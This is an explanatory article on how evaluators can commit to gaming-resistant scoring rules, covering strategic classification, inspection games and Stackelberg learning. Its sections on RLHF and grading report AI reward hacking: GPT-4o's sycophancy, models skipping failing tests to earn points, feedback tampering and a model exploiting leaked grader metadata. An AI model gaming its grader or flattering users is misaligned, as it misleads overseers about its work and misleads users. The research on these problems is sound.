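# Committing to feedback rules that resist gaming, and what the commitment costs in accuracy

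## What does it mean for an evaluator to commit to a rule?

An evaluator is a party whose score, verdict or reward someone else wants, such as a bank that grades loan applicants, an examiner, a person who rates a chatbot's answers, or a computer model that stands in for that person. The applicant, the pupil and the chatbot are evaluated parties. When a reward depends on a score, the evaluated party has a reason to manipulate the score. An evaluator who expects this can commit to a scoring rule, which means choosing it with that reaction in mind, fixing it before anyone acts, and keeping to it even when another rule would later look better. Commitment usually reduces accuracy, because rules that resist manipulation often ignore or discount evidence that the evaluator would like to use once the work has been submitted.

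*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school that admits pupils by statistical prediction would want to count them. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. The count then reflects the parents' interest in admission rules more than it reflects anything about the child. A school that expected this might leave books out of its formula, giving up a predictor that worked well as long as nobody knew the school used it.

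Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet and got an admiring reply. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists several changes that may each have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up is decent evidence of a good answer, but it stops being so once a model is trained to produce answers that get a thumbs-up.

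### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Gaming means changing what the evaluator sees in order to raise the score, without improving what the evaluator cares about. Improvement means changing that quality itself, so that the party deserves the higher score. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Podimata (2025), distinguishes the two by whether the changed feature causes the outcome or only accompanies it. Studying more makes a pupil a better student, while opening more credit cards may make an applicant look more creditworthy without making them so. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for conduct that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. The wider sense, which includes outright cheating, suits AI systems better because it is often unclear which rules apply to them.

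Goodhart's law describes the general problem. Its familiar wording is Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the link between those measures and inflation had broken down.

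Goodhart's law, as a slogan, doesn't specify how bad the results get when a measure is pushed too far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how rare very large gaps are. Picking the top scorer from many candidates selects for both quality and error, so if huge errors are more common than great quality, the winner's score is mostly error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent, and find that dependence does not change the result when both have light tails.

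### Training an AI on human feedback

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when they cannot write down what a good output is but people can recognise one. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, the developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes any answer and returns a single number estimating how much the raters would like it.

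The language model then writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this role the language model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. It counts as an evaluated party because training pushes it towards whatever scores well, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

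The raters set the standard, but for most of training only the reward model, an imperfect copy of their judgement, scores the policy. Lambert writes that when training runs too long, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while quality, as measured by fresh human judgements or separate tests, peaks and then falls. He distinguishes this over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning a high score from the reward model, for example by giving long, confident answers or using rare words that happen to raise the score. Developers limit this by penalising the policy for moving far from the starting model, but Lambert thinks the problem is unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model.

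Besides using RLHF, developers now train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which a program scores. These programs have loopholes too. For example, a model can mark failing tests as "skip" to get the points. All of these exploits rely on errors in a scorer that doesn't change. Feedback tampering, by contrast, means influencing the people or process that produce the feedback, for instance by changing what raters approve of.

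Models can also respond to what they believe the scoring rule is. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026) describes OpenAI research from July 2026 in which a model, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after finding leftover metadata indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers. To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded. The difference between the copies' outputs grew as reinforcement learning went on. Outright cheating nevertheless seems to be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The two findings are compatible because a model that attends closely to its grader will behave well as long as it believes the grader punishes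 cheating.

### Leader, follower and the rule that re-estimation finds

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and cannot take the move back. A follower sees the move and then chooses the action that serves it best, called its best response. Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects can alter their features at a cost. It treats the evaluator as the leader, which publishes a rule, and each evaluated party as a follower, which weighs the benefit of a favorable classification against the cost of changing its features. The leader's advantage is that it can anticipate the best response when it chooses the rule.

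Most evaluators don't commit to a rule, but collect data, fit a rule, and fit another when they notice that the first has become less accurate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes such an evaluator with a simple model. For example, a search engine might rank websites by an observable signal, where the sites differ in both relevance and skill at search-engine optimisation. Before the sites react, the data might justify a weight of 1 on the signal. Once the engine applies that weight, the sites manipulate the signal, and it becomes a worse guide to relevance. The engine then estimates a lower weight, the sites manipulate the signal a little less, and the next estimate shifts again.

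Each of these estimates is an after-the-fact best rule, which economists call ex-post optimal. It is the most accurate rule for the data already produced, taking the behaviour behind the data as given. The process may settle, as it does at a weight of 0.7 in Frankel and Kartik's illustration. The engine uses 0.7, gathers the resulting data, runs the regression and gets 0.7 again. A rule that is after-the-fact best for the behaviour it provokes is called a fixed-point rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Performative Prediction* that repeated re-estimation reaches such a point if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and the data shift only moderately when the rule changes. If any one of these conditions fails, the process may never settle.

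Frankel and Kartik show that an evaluator can do better than the fixed point, where it has no reason left to revise its rule. With commitment, it would choose a lower weight, say 0.6, because less gaming leaves the signal more informative. A weight of about 0.75 would then fit the resulting data best, but the evaluator has to keep using 0.6 despite the apparent improvement.

Commitment can also call for bolder forecasts. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the forecast for a biased coin pulls the coin's actual bias towards itself. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a pull of 0.2, their formulas give a weight of 0.2 for an evaluator who faces no reaction, 0.25 at the fixed point and 0.33 for one who anticipates the reaction. Bolder forecasts make this coin easier to predict. The case for leaning less on the data applies when the reaction makes the data less reliable, as gaming does.

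### An inspection game

The smallest example of a commitment has two players, each with two moves. A learner hands in honest or gamed work, and an evaluator either accepts it on trust or checks it. In each cell below, the evaluator's payoff comes first and the learner's second.

| | Learner is honest | Learner games |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator trusts | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Evaluator checks | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

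Honest work is worth 3 to the evaluator, or 2 if the evaluator checks it. Gamed work is worth 0 if the evaluator misses it and 1 if the evaluator catches it. The learner gets 2 for honest work, 3 for gaming that the evaluator misses, and 0 for gaming that the evaluator catches. Tax audits and fare inspections have the same incentive structure.

Suppose both sides move at once. If the evaluator trusts, the learner does better by gaming, and if the learner games, the evaluator does better by checking. If the evaluator checks, the learner does better by being honest, and if the learner is honest, the evaluator does better by trusting. No pair of fixed moves is stable, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each side randomising so that the other is indifferent between its two moves. If the evaluator checks with probability p, the learner gets 3(1 − p) from gaming and 2 from honesty, which are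 equal at p = 1/3. If the learner games with probability q, the evaluator gets 3(1 − q) from trusting and 2 − q from checking, which are equal at q = 1/2. In equilibrium, the evaluator gets 1.5 on average and the learner gets 2.

If the evaluator now commits in advance to checking one time in three, and the learner knows this, honesty becomes a best response for the learner. When the learner is honest, the evaluator gets 3 if it doesn't check and 2 if it does, for an average of about 2.67.

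The evaluator checks at the same rate with or without the commitment. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that this holds for every two-by-two game with the same cyclic pattern of preferences, and that the follower's payoff does not change either. Only the evaluator gains, because the learner goes from gaming half the work to gaming none of it. More generally, a leader who may randomise never does worse by committing than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates this known result in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, with the proviso that the follower must be able to observe the commitment.

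Every check now falls on honest work and finds nothing. Each check still takes 1 point from the evaluator, or a third of a point on average, so the evaluator gets 2.67 instead of 3, as the table shows.

When a check is due, the evaluator is tempted to skip it. A learner who believed the announcement has been honest, so trusting the learner would give the evaluator 3, while checking gives 2. But a learner who foresees the skipped check will game, and the two are back at 1.5. An announcement alone therefore achieves nothing. The evaluator needs something that holds it to the schedule. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place, with odds the other side can verify.

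If the evaluator checks exactly one time in three, the learner gets 2 whether it games or is honest, but the evaluator gets 0.33 if the learner games and 2.67 if it is honest. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that when the best commitment requires randomisation, the follower almost always has another best reply that hurts the leader. The usual remedy is to check slightly more often. At 35 per cent, gaming earns the learner 1.95 against 2 for honesty, and the evaluator still gets 2.65. This works if the evaluator knows the learner's payoffs. If undetected gaming were worth 4 to the learner instead of 3, checking 35 per cent of the time would not deter it, and the evaluator would need to check more than half the time. The safety margin therefore has to cover the evaluator's uncertainty about how much the learner gains from gaming.

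### Three baselines for accuracy cost

Did the commitment in the inspection game cost the evaluator a third of a point, or did it earn 1.17? Both, depending on whether the comparison is with a learner who would have been honest anyway or with the equilibrium at 1.5. Claims about the accuracy of gaming-resistant rules have the same ambiguity, with three baselines in play:

- **No gaming:** the accuracy of the best rule in a world where nobody reacts to it.
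- **The after-the-fact best rule:** the best accuracy available on the data that the committed rule has produced.
- **The fixed-point rule:** the accuracy of the rule at which re-estimation settles, on the behaviour that this rule provokes.

Frankel and Kartik's model gives numbers for all three. If true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill at gaming, a rule with weight β has an average squared error of (1 − β)² + kβ⁴, where k measures how much gaming ability varies. An evaluator who ignores the signal has an error of 1. The first term is the loss from underusing an honest signal. The second is the noise from gaming, which grows steeply with β because a higher weight leads to more gaming and also lets more of it into the score. When k is about 0.87, the fixed point is a weight of 0.7. The committed rule has a weight of 0.6 and an error of 0.27.

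| Baseline | Error of the baseline | Accuracy cost of the committed rule |
|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0 | 0.27 |
| After-the-fact best rule | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Fixed-point rule | 0.30 | −0.03 (a gain) |

The same rule can therefore look much less accurate, slightly less accurate or more accurate, depending on what it is compared with. An evaluator deciding whether to commit should compare it with the fixed-point rule, since re-estimation is the realistic alternative. The gap to the after-the-fact best rule measures how tempting it will be to break the commitment later. The gap to a world without gaming is the largest and the easiest to misread, because most of it is damage that no choice of weight could have avoided. An evaluator who kept the original weight of 1 and let the gaming happen would have an error of 0.87.

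## How does a rule announced in advance withstand gaming?

Frankel and Kartik's evaluator limits gaming by putting less weight on the signal. When the verdict is yes or no, the evaluator can instead raise the threshold for a yes. If a bank knows that any applicant can raise their credit score by 20 points, it can raise its cutoff by 20 points. Hardt and colleagues work out when this is the best an evaluator can do.

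### The game

Each member of a population has features x and a true label h(x), which is 1 for the deserving and −1 for the undeserving. The evaluator publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for any set of features. Each member can then change its features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and its best response is the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected member moves to the lowest-cost acceptable features if they cost less than 2 to reach, and otherwise keeps its original features.

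The evaluator's payoff is the share of the population it judges correctly. The correct verdict depends on the original features, so in this model changing them never makes anyone more deserving and always counts as gaming. The strategic maximum is the highest share that any published rule can achieve once everyone has responded to it. Even an evaluator who knows every true label may fall short of 100 per cent, because deserving and undeserving members may be able to reach the same features.

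### Raising the bar

Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and those above 0.5 deserve acceptance. The evaluator sees a score, which equals quality unless the applicant pays to raise it. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising the score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise it by more than 0.2.

With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone who starts between 0.3 and 0.5 raises their score to the cut-off, and the evaluator wrongly accepts 20 per cent of all applicants. With a cut-off of 0.7, applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores and get in, while those below 0.5 are too far away for the move to be worthwhile, so the evaluator misjudges nobody. Just as many people raise their scores as before, but now they are all deserving applicants, who would have been accepted without doing so if nobody gamed the test.

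The 0.7 cut-off makes no errors, so the evaluator has no reason to abandon it afterwards. But nobody's score now lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so any cut-off in that gap fits the data equally well. An evaluator who refitted the rule and put the cut-off in the middle of the gap, at 0.6, would wrongly accept 10 per cent of the next applicants.

Now suppose that half the applicants, at every level of quality, cannot raise their scores at all, perhaps because they lack the money.

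| Cut-off | Misjudged if everyone can move | Undeserving accepted if half can move | Deserving rejected if half can move | Total misjudged if half can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

With any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the evaluator misjudges 10 per cent of applicants, and cut-offs outside that range do worse. Raising the cut-off within the range only exchanges one kind of error for another. Some error is unavoidable here because applicants differ in their ability to game. If they could all game to the same extent, the evaluator could correct for it exactly.

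Re-estimation never settles in this version because no rule is a fixed point. When the bar is at 0.7, every applicant who scores between 0.5 and 0.7 is deserving but unable to move, so an evaluator who later learns how the rejected applicants turned out will want to lower the bar to 0.5. The undeserving movers then gather exactly at 0.5, and a slightly higher bar looks perfect. The evaluator keeps raising the bar and the movers keep following it, until at about 0.57 it excludes so many deserving applicants that 0.5 looks better again. An evaluator who wants a stable rule therefore has to commit to one.

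### Which costs make the problem easy

Most evaluators look at many features, so they have to choose a region of acceptable combinations. Hardt and colleagues show that they need to choose only a single number if costs are separable, that is, if c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, each set of features has its own cost. Moving to a set with a higher cost costs the difference, and moving to one with a lower cost is free. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the 50 extra books, and going from 100 to 50 costs nothing. For a spammer, the cost is lost revenue, since a message earns less without its link to malware.

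Suppose the evaluator publishes a complicated rule, and the lowest price among the features it accepts is s. People whose features are priced above s − 2 will move there if they need to, and nobody else will find it worthwhile to reach any accepted features. Who ends up accepted therefore depends only on s, so the evaluator can get the same result with a simpler rule that accepts all features priced at s or more. To choose s, the algorithm counts the errors that a threshold at s − 2 would make on labelled examples for each candidate s, and picks the s with the fewest. The published threshold is 2 higher than the one it enforces, because 2 is the highest cost anyone will bear to be accepted. In the cut-off example, the corresponding gap was 0.2, because moving that far costs 1, which is what acceptance is worth there.

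The resulting rule ranks people by how hard their features are to fake, so a feature that predicts well but is easy to change gets little weight. The rule can be much less accurate than would be possible without gaming, but no other rule announced in advance would do better against the same gaming. The algorithm is also fast when learning the true labels would be computationally intractable, because gaming blurs the fine distinctions that made the labels hard to learn.

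Not all costs are separable. Some members may have several ways to get ahead, each with its own costs, and will use whichever costs them least. The evaluator then needs a bar for each route and should accept only those who clear all of them. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to this case, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes. They also prove that for general costs it is NP-hard even to come very close to the strategic maximum, so a fast method for doing so would give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known one. This holds even if the evaluator knows every true label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. In their proof, every move costs either 1.5, which members will accept, or 2.5, which is too much for them. Accepting one set of features lets in everyone within reach of it, and choosing which sets to accept becomes as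 hard as a logic puzzle with many interlocking constraints.

Gaming can also make a rule impossible to learn from examples, however much computing power the evaluator has. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a family of rules on a line that is very easy to learn when nobody moves. But if everyone can move a fixed distance, no number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal rule. The construction is artificial because it hides information in the decimal places of the accepted points, which a bank or school would not do. They also prove that learning remains possible whenever both the rules and the possible moves can be described by a formula using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear classifiers, decision trees and common neural networks, so the negative result is mostly a warning against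 assuming that rules can be learned whenever the possible moves are simple.

### A test on review spam

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 of the 60 available features and made a rough estimate of how much changing each one would burden a spammer. They assigned a high burden to gaining followers and to removing a web address or phone number, since the spam loses its purpose without one. They set the burden of adding words or capital letters at a tenth of that. For comparison, they used a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight boundary and doesn't account for gaming.

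They then deliberately violated the algorithm's assumptions. They gave it a randomly distorted version of the true costs, and they made the true costs non-separable by including a squared-distance term. They also varied how far spammers were willing to move. The algorithm beat the support vector machine even with substantial errors in the costs and only a small amount of gaming.

Hybrid classifiers often did better still. They treat the support vector machine's score as one more feature that is fairly hard to fake, which restores some of the predictive power lost by a rule based only on how hard features are to fake. The right weight for this score depends on how much gaming the evaluator expects.

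The researchers simulated the gaming by computing each spammer's best response from a formula. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates wrong assumptions about how hard it is to game, but it doesn't test spammers who behave differently from the model. The researchers also never retrained the support vector machine on gamed data, so they showed that the method beats an evaluator who ignores gaming, but not one who keeps retraining.

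### Learning what the evaluator does not know

To set the bar, the evaluator needs to know what gaming costs and how much acceptance is worth, and it needs labelled examples from before anyone had a reason to game. In practice it may have none of these. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies an evaluator that sees the features people submit after gaming, but never their original features or their costs, which may differ from person to person. In each round the evaluator publishes a linear rule, one person responds, and the evaluator then learns that person's true label. What people submit reveals something about their costs, just as purchases reveal something about a buyer's tastes. Only the undeserving are strategic in this model, since a good spam filter should not require honest senders to disguise their emails.

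The measure of performance is Stackelberg regret, which is the evaluator's total loss minus the loss it would have had under the best single rule, given how people would have responded to that rule. Ordinary regret instead compares the evaluator with the rule that would have done best on the features people actually submitted. An evaluator could therefore have low ordinary regret while provoking far more gaming than necessary.

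Dong and colleagues' algorithm shifts the published rule slightly in a random direction, observes the loss and uses it to estimate which way to adjust. For this to work, the effort needed to change one's features must grow faster than the size of the change, for example by quadrupling when the change doubles. If nobody is strategic, regret over n rounds grows like √n. If a fixed share of people are strategic, it grows like n^(3/4) and with the square root of the number of features. Halving the average regret per round then takes 16 times as many rounds instead of 4.

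Other researchers describe the possible moves with a graph, where a link between two sets of features means a person can change from one to the other. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use such a graph to show how halving, a standard learning method, fails. Halving keeps a list of candidate rules, follows the majority and removes the candidates that turn out to be wrong.

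In their counterexample, there are ten certificates, and each candidate rule accepts the holders of a different one. A deserving applicant could obtain any of them. No certificate has majority support among the rules, so the evaluator accepts none, and the applicant obtains nothing and is wrongly rejected. This mistake eliminates no candidate rule, because the applicant would have satisfied any one of them, so it can recur in every round forever.

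The remedy is to require much less support for acceptance. If each person can reach at most Δ other sets of features, the evaluator should accept a set when at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it. Every mistake then eliminates at least 1/(Δ + 2) of those candidates. If one of N candidates is perfect, the evaluator makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes. With 1,000 candidates and ten possible moves, that limit is about 83, compared with 10 for halving if nobody gamed. Some dependence on Δ is unavoidable, since Ahmadi and colleagues describe cases in which every deterministic method makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes.

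*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proves that randomising does not remove this dependence in the long run if one candidate rule is perfect. If none is, randomising greatly reduces regret, which then grows no faster than in ordinary learning without gaming. One of the paper's algorithms occasionally accepts everyone for a round. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the evaluator sees the genuine ones and can check all the candidate rules against them. The drawback is that some undeserving people are accepted in those rounds.

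These bounds assume that the evaluator knows which moves are possible. Hutton and colleagues note that if it knows nothing about them, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules instead of its logarithm. But Ahmadi and colleagues show that a graph containing all the possible moves and some impossible ones still gives a similar guarantee, with a larger Δ. An evaluator that is unsure what people can fake should therefore assume too much rather than too little.

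A rule may also change how hard it is to game. A school that starts to reward essays may create a market for essay coaching, which makes good essays easier to fake. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that knows how hard gaming is now and knows that its rule will affect how hard it is later, but not by how much.

### Followers who mislead a learning leader

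All of these learning methods assume that people respond to the current rule in whatever way benefits them most right now. That is reasonable for someone who applies once, but someone who will face the evaluator again may do better by accepting a loss now so that the evaluator learns something false.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher raids one. The ranger thinks the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from a successful raid on area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains about 1 by catching the poacher and loses 1 otherwise.

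Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with 0 and the ranger with 0.5. Against a known type B, the ranger should split its time evenly, which gives both of them 0. So if the ranger works out the type from past raids, type A does better by behaving like type B. The ranger then splits its time evenly, type A raids area 1 for an average gain of 1, and the ranger gets 0 whichever type it faces.

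The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when it seems to face type B. Area 2 is then the better target for a real type B. A type A imitating type B must raid area 2 too, where it loses on average, so it stops pretending. The ranger averages 0.2475, only slightly less than the 0.25 it would average if poachers were always honest.

Such a simple fix isn't always available. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best defence against deception is computationally intractable in general, though ignoring the deception can lead to arbitrarily large losses. In some games, deception helps the leader too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperating can persuade the leader to commit to cooperation, which leaves both better off.

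In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower act out any preferences at all, not only those of a type the leader already has in mind. In one example, the leader must give the follower at least the value of its outside option to secure its cooperation. If that option is worth 0.1, the leader keeps 0.9. By behaving as if the option were worth 1, the follower gets 1 and the leader gets nothing. A follower who knows both sides' payoffs can compute its best deception efficiently. The leader is guaranteed only the payoff it could secure against a follower trying to hurt it, which is 0 in this example. Keeping the leader's goals secret offers limited protection, since Chen et al. (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, show that a follower can learn the best deception by trying different behaviour and watching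 how the leader's commitments change.

The leader can make deception less rewarding by learning more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a follower who values a payoff in the next round at only a fraction γ of the same payoff now. If the leader waits D rounds before using what it observes, the follower gains from misleading it only after D rounds, when the gain is worth much less to the follower. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula gives a delay of 70 rounds for γ = 0.9, and 922 rounds for γ = 0.99, to ensure that the follower never sacrifices more than 0.01 in any round. In effect the leader makes a series of temporary commitments, which must last longer if the follower is more patient. If the follower cares about the future as much as the present, no finite delay is enough.

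A seller who deals repeatedly with one patient buyer, whose valuation is fixed and private, can't gain by adjusting its price to what the buyer does. The buyer rejects high prices because accepting one would mean continuing to pay it, so the seller might as well post the best one-round price forever. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, but argue that pricing is an unusual case. They prove that in randomly generated games, the chance that a leader can profit from learning about a fully strategic follower approaches certainty as the number of possible follower types grows.

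In Albert and colleagues' model, the leader maximises its average payoff over types whose frequencies it knows. Earlier work found that a fixed policy was optimal for leaders who maximise their worst-case payoff. The leader in the model must also be able to commit to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, Albert and colleagues note, the ratchet effect sets in, where workers who expect high output to bring a higher quota produce less.

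Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how a leader's losses grow with a follower's willingness to mislead it. The leader estimates the follower's private type from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower has a manipulation budget, defined as the total squared distance between its actions and its immediate best responses. If the budget is zero, the leader's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A larger budget raises regret roughly in proportion, and if the budget grows in step with the number of rounds, the leader keeps losing about the same amount per round however long it learns. No estimation method avoids this, although a little manipulation can help a leader whose estimates are biased by partly cancelling the bias.

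## Why would an evaluator commit to using less than it knows?

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the evaluator knows how quality and skill at gaming vary across the population and how people will respond to any rule it publishes. It still does best by putting less weight on the evidence than a regression would justify. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can see where the gain from underweighting comes from and how large it is.

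### Natural action and gaming ability

Each person has two traits. The natural action, η, is the score the person would produce if nothing depended on it, and it is what the evaluator wants to measure. Gaming ability, γ, is how strongly the person inflates the score when something does depend on it. In the earlier search-engine example, η is a site's relevance and γ is its skill at optimisation. The evaluator sees only the final score, x, and publishes a linear rule that gives each person an award of βx + β₀, where β is the weight on the score. The award might be a search ranking, a loan or a scholarship.

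Everyone wants a high award. Inflating the score by d raises the award by βd and costs the person d²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. The person stops when a little more inflation would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when d/(mγ) = β. The submitted score is therefore

x = η + mβγ.

The evaluator's loss is the average squared gap between the award and η. Frankel and Kartik split it into two parts. *Lost information* is the error the evaluator would still make with the best linear estimate from the scores people actually submit, so it measures how much less informative gaming has made those scores. *Misallocation* is the extra error from using any other rule on the same scores. A fixed-point rule has no misallocation by definition. If a rule ignores the score, all of its loss is misallocation, because nobody games and the scores reveal quality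 perfectly, but the evaluator doesn't use them.

### A worked case

Let m = 1, and let the two traits be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The constant β₀ can cancel out the averages, including the average amount of gaming. The award then misses η by β²γ − (1 − β)η, and the average square of that is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

This is the error formula from the three-baselines example with its k set to 1.

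An evaluator who regresses η on the submitted scores x gets a weight of cov(x, η)/var(x) = 1/(1 + β²). At the fixed point this weight equals β, so β³ + β = 1 and β is about 0.682. Minimising the loss instead gives 2β³ + β = 1, and β is about 0.590.

| Weight used | Weight a regression would then suggest | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the score) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
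| 0.590 (committed) | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.682 (fixed point) | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (ignores gaming) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An evaluator who ignores gaming does no better than one who ignores the score. Re-estimating until the weight settles at a fixed point removes about two-thirds of that loss. Commitment removes a further 0.028, because it reduces the loss of information by 0.060 but adds 0.031 in misallocation by underusing the score. Once the scores are in, the evaluator could eliminate that 0.031 by switching to a weight of 0.742, which is higher than the fixed point.

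### Why a small retreat always helps

At the fixed point, the evaluator is already using the best weight for the scores it receives, so misallocation is at its minimum of zero and a small change in the weight barely raises it. Lost information, however, falls steadily as the weight comes down. Lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces lost information by 0.0064 and adds 0.0004 in misallocation. Lowering it by 0.1 reduces lost information by ten times as much, 0.064, but adds about ninety times as much misallocation, 0.036. The best weight to commit to is the one at which misallocation rises as fast as lost information falls.

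The argument shows only that lowering the weight slightly is an improvement. Frankel and Kartik also prove that the best weight overall is positive and lower than every positive fixed point. This is harder to prove because the loss can have several local minima.

Any weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 does better than the fixed point in this case, so the evaluator doesn't need to find 0.590 exactly. Cutting the re-estimated weight by any amount up to a quarter would be an improvement.

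### How much the commitment is worth

Frankel and Kartik measure how exposed a score is to gaming by multiplying m by the standard deviation of gaming ability, then dividing by the standard deviation of natural actions. The result is 1 in the worked case, and higher stakes raise it. As it falls to zero, the committed weight and the fixed point both approach 1, leaving nothing for commitment to fix. As it grows without limit, both weights shrink towards zero, and the committed weight approaches 79 per cent of the fixed point.

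By then neither rule uses the score much, so commitment reduces the loss only slightly at this extreme too. If the traits are uncorrelated, the formulas imply that commitment never removes more than about 9 per cent of the fixed point's loss, and the worked case is close to that maximum. An evaluator who has ignored gaming altogether would gain far more from starting to re-estimate.

Commitment is much more valuable when the people who game most are also the worst. Sellers who pay for fake reviews, for example, may well be the ones who cut corners on their products. Their faking brings bad products' ratings closer to those of good ones, so a small difference in ratings indicates a large difference in quality. An evaluator who re-estimates how ratings relate to quality will therefore give ratings more weight. That encourages more faking, which brings the ratings even closer together.

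With a correlation of −0.5 and everything else as in the worked case, the loss is 0.53 at the fixed point and 0.43 under the committed rule. With a correlation of −0.99 and an exposure of 0.26, the only fixed point is a weight of about 3.5, with a loss of 0.69, while the committed weight is about 1.6, with a loss of 0.01. Frankel and Kartik prove that in the limit the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the score, while the committed rule is almost perfect. The committed weight here is above 1, the weight that would be right if nobody gamed, so "holding back" means using less weight than re-estimation would lead to, and that weight can still be large.

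### Where the result stops holding

As in the cut-off example, the evaluator could correct exactly for gaming if everyone did it to the same extent, and in this model it would then gain nothing by committing. So the result depends on people gaming to different degrees, unless something else, such as a ceiling on scores, makes the scores less informative. Frankel and Kartik's appendix gives an example of a ceiling, a pass/fail version in which faking a pass is equally hard for everyone who needs to do it.

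Suppose half the candidates are qualified and always pass, while the rest can fake a pass by paying 0.3. The evaluator wants to award 1 to the qualified and 0 to the others. If it awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, everyone passes and the loss is 0.5. Re-estimation then cuts the award for a pass to 0.5, but faking is still worthwhile, so everyone keeps passing and the loss is 0.25. If the evaluator instead commits to 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail, faking brings no net gain. Unqualified candidates fail honestly, and the loss falls to about 0.12. The evaluator now knows exactly who is qualified, but it must still award 0.65 and 0.35 as though it were unsure. Narrowing the gap between the awards slightly doesn't help here, because nobody stops faking until the gap is down to 0.3.

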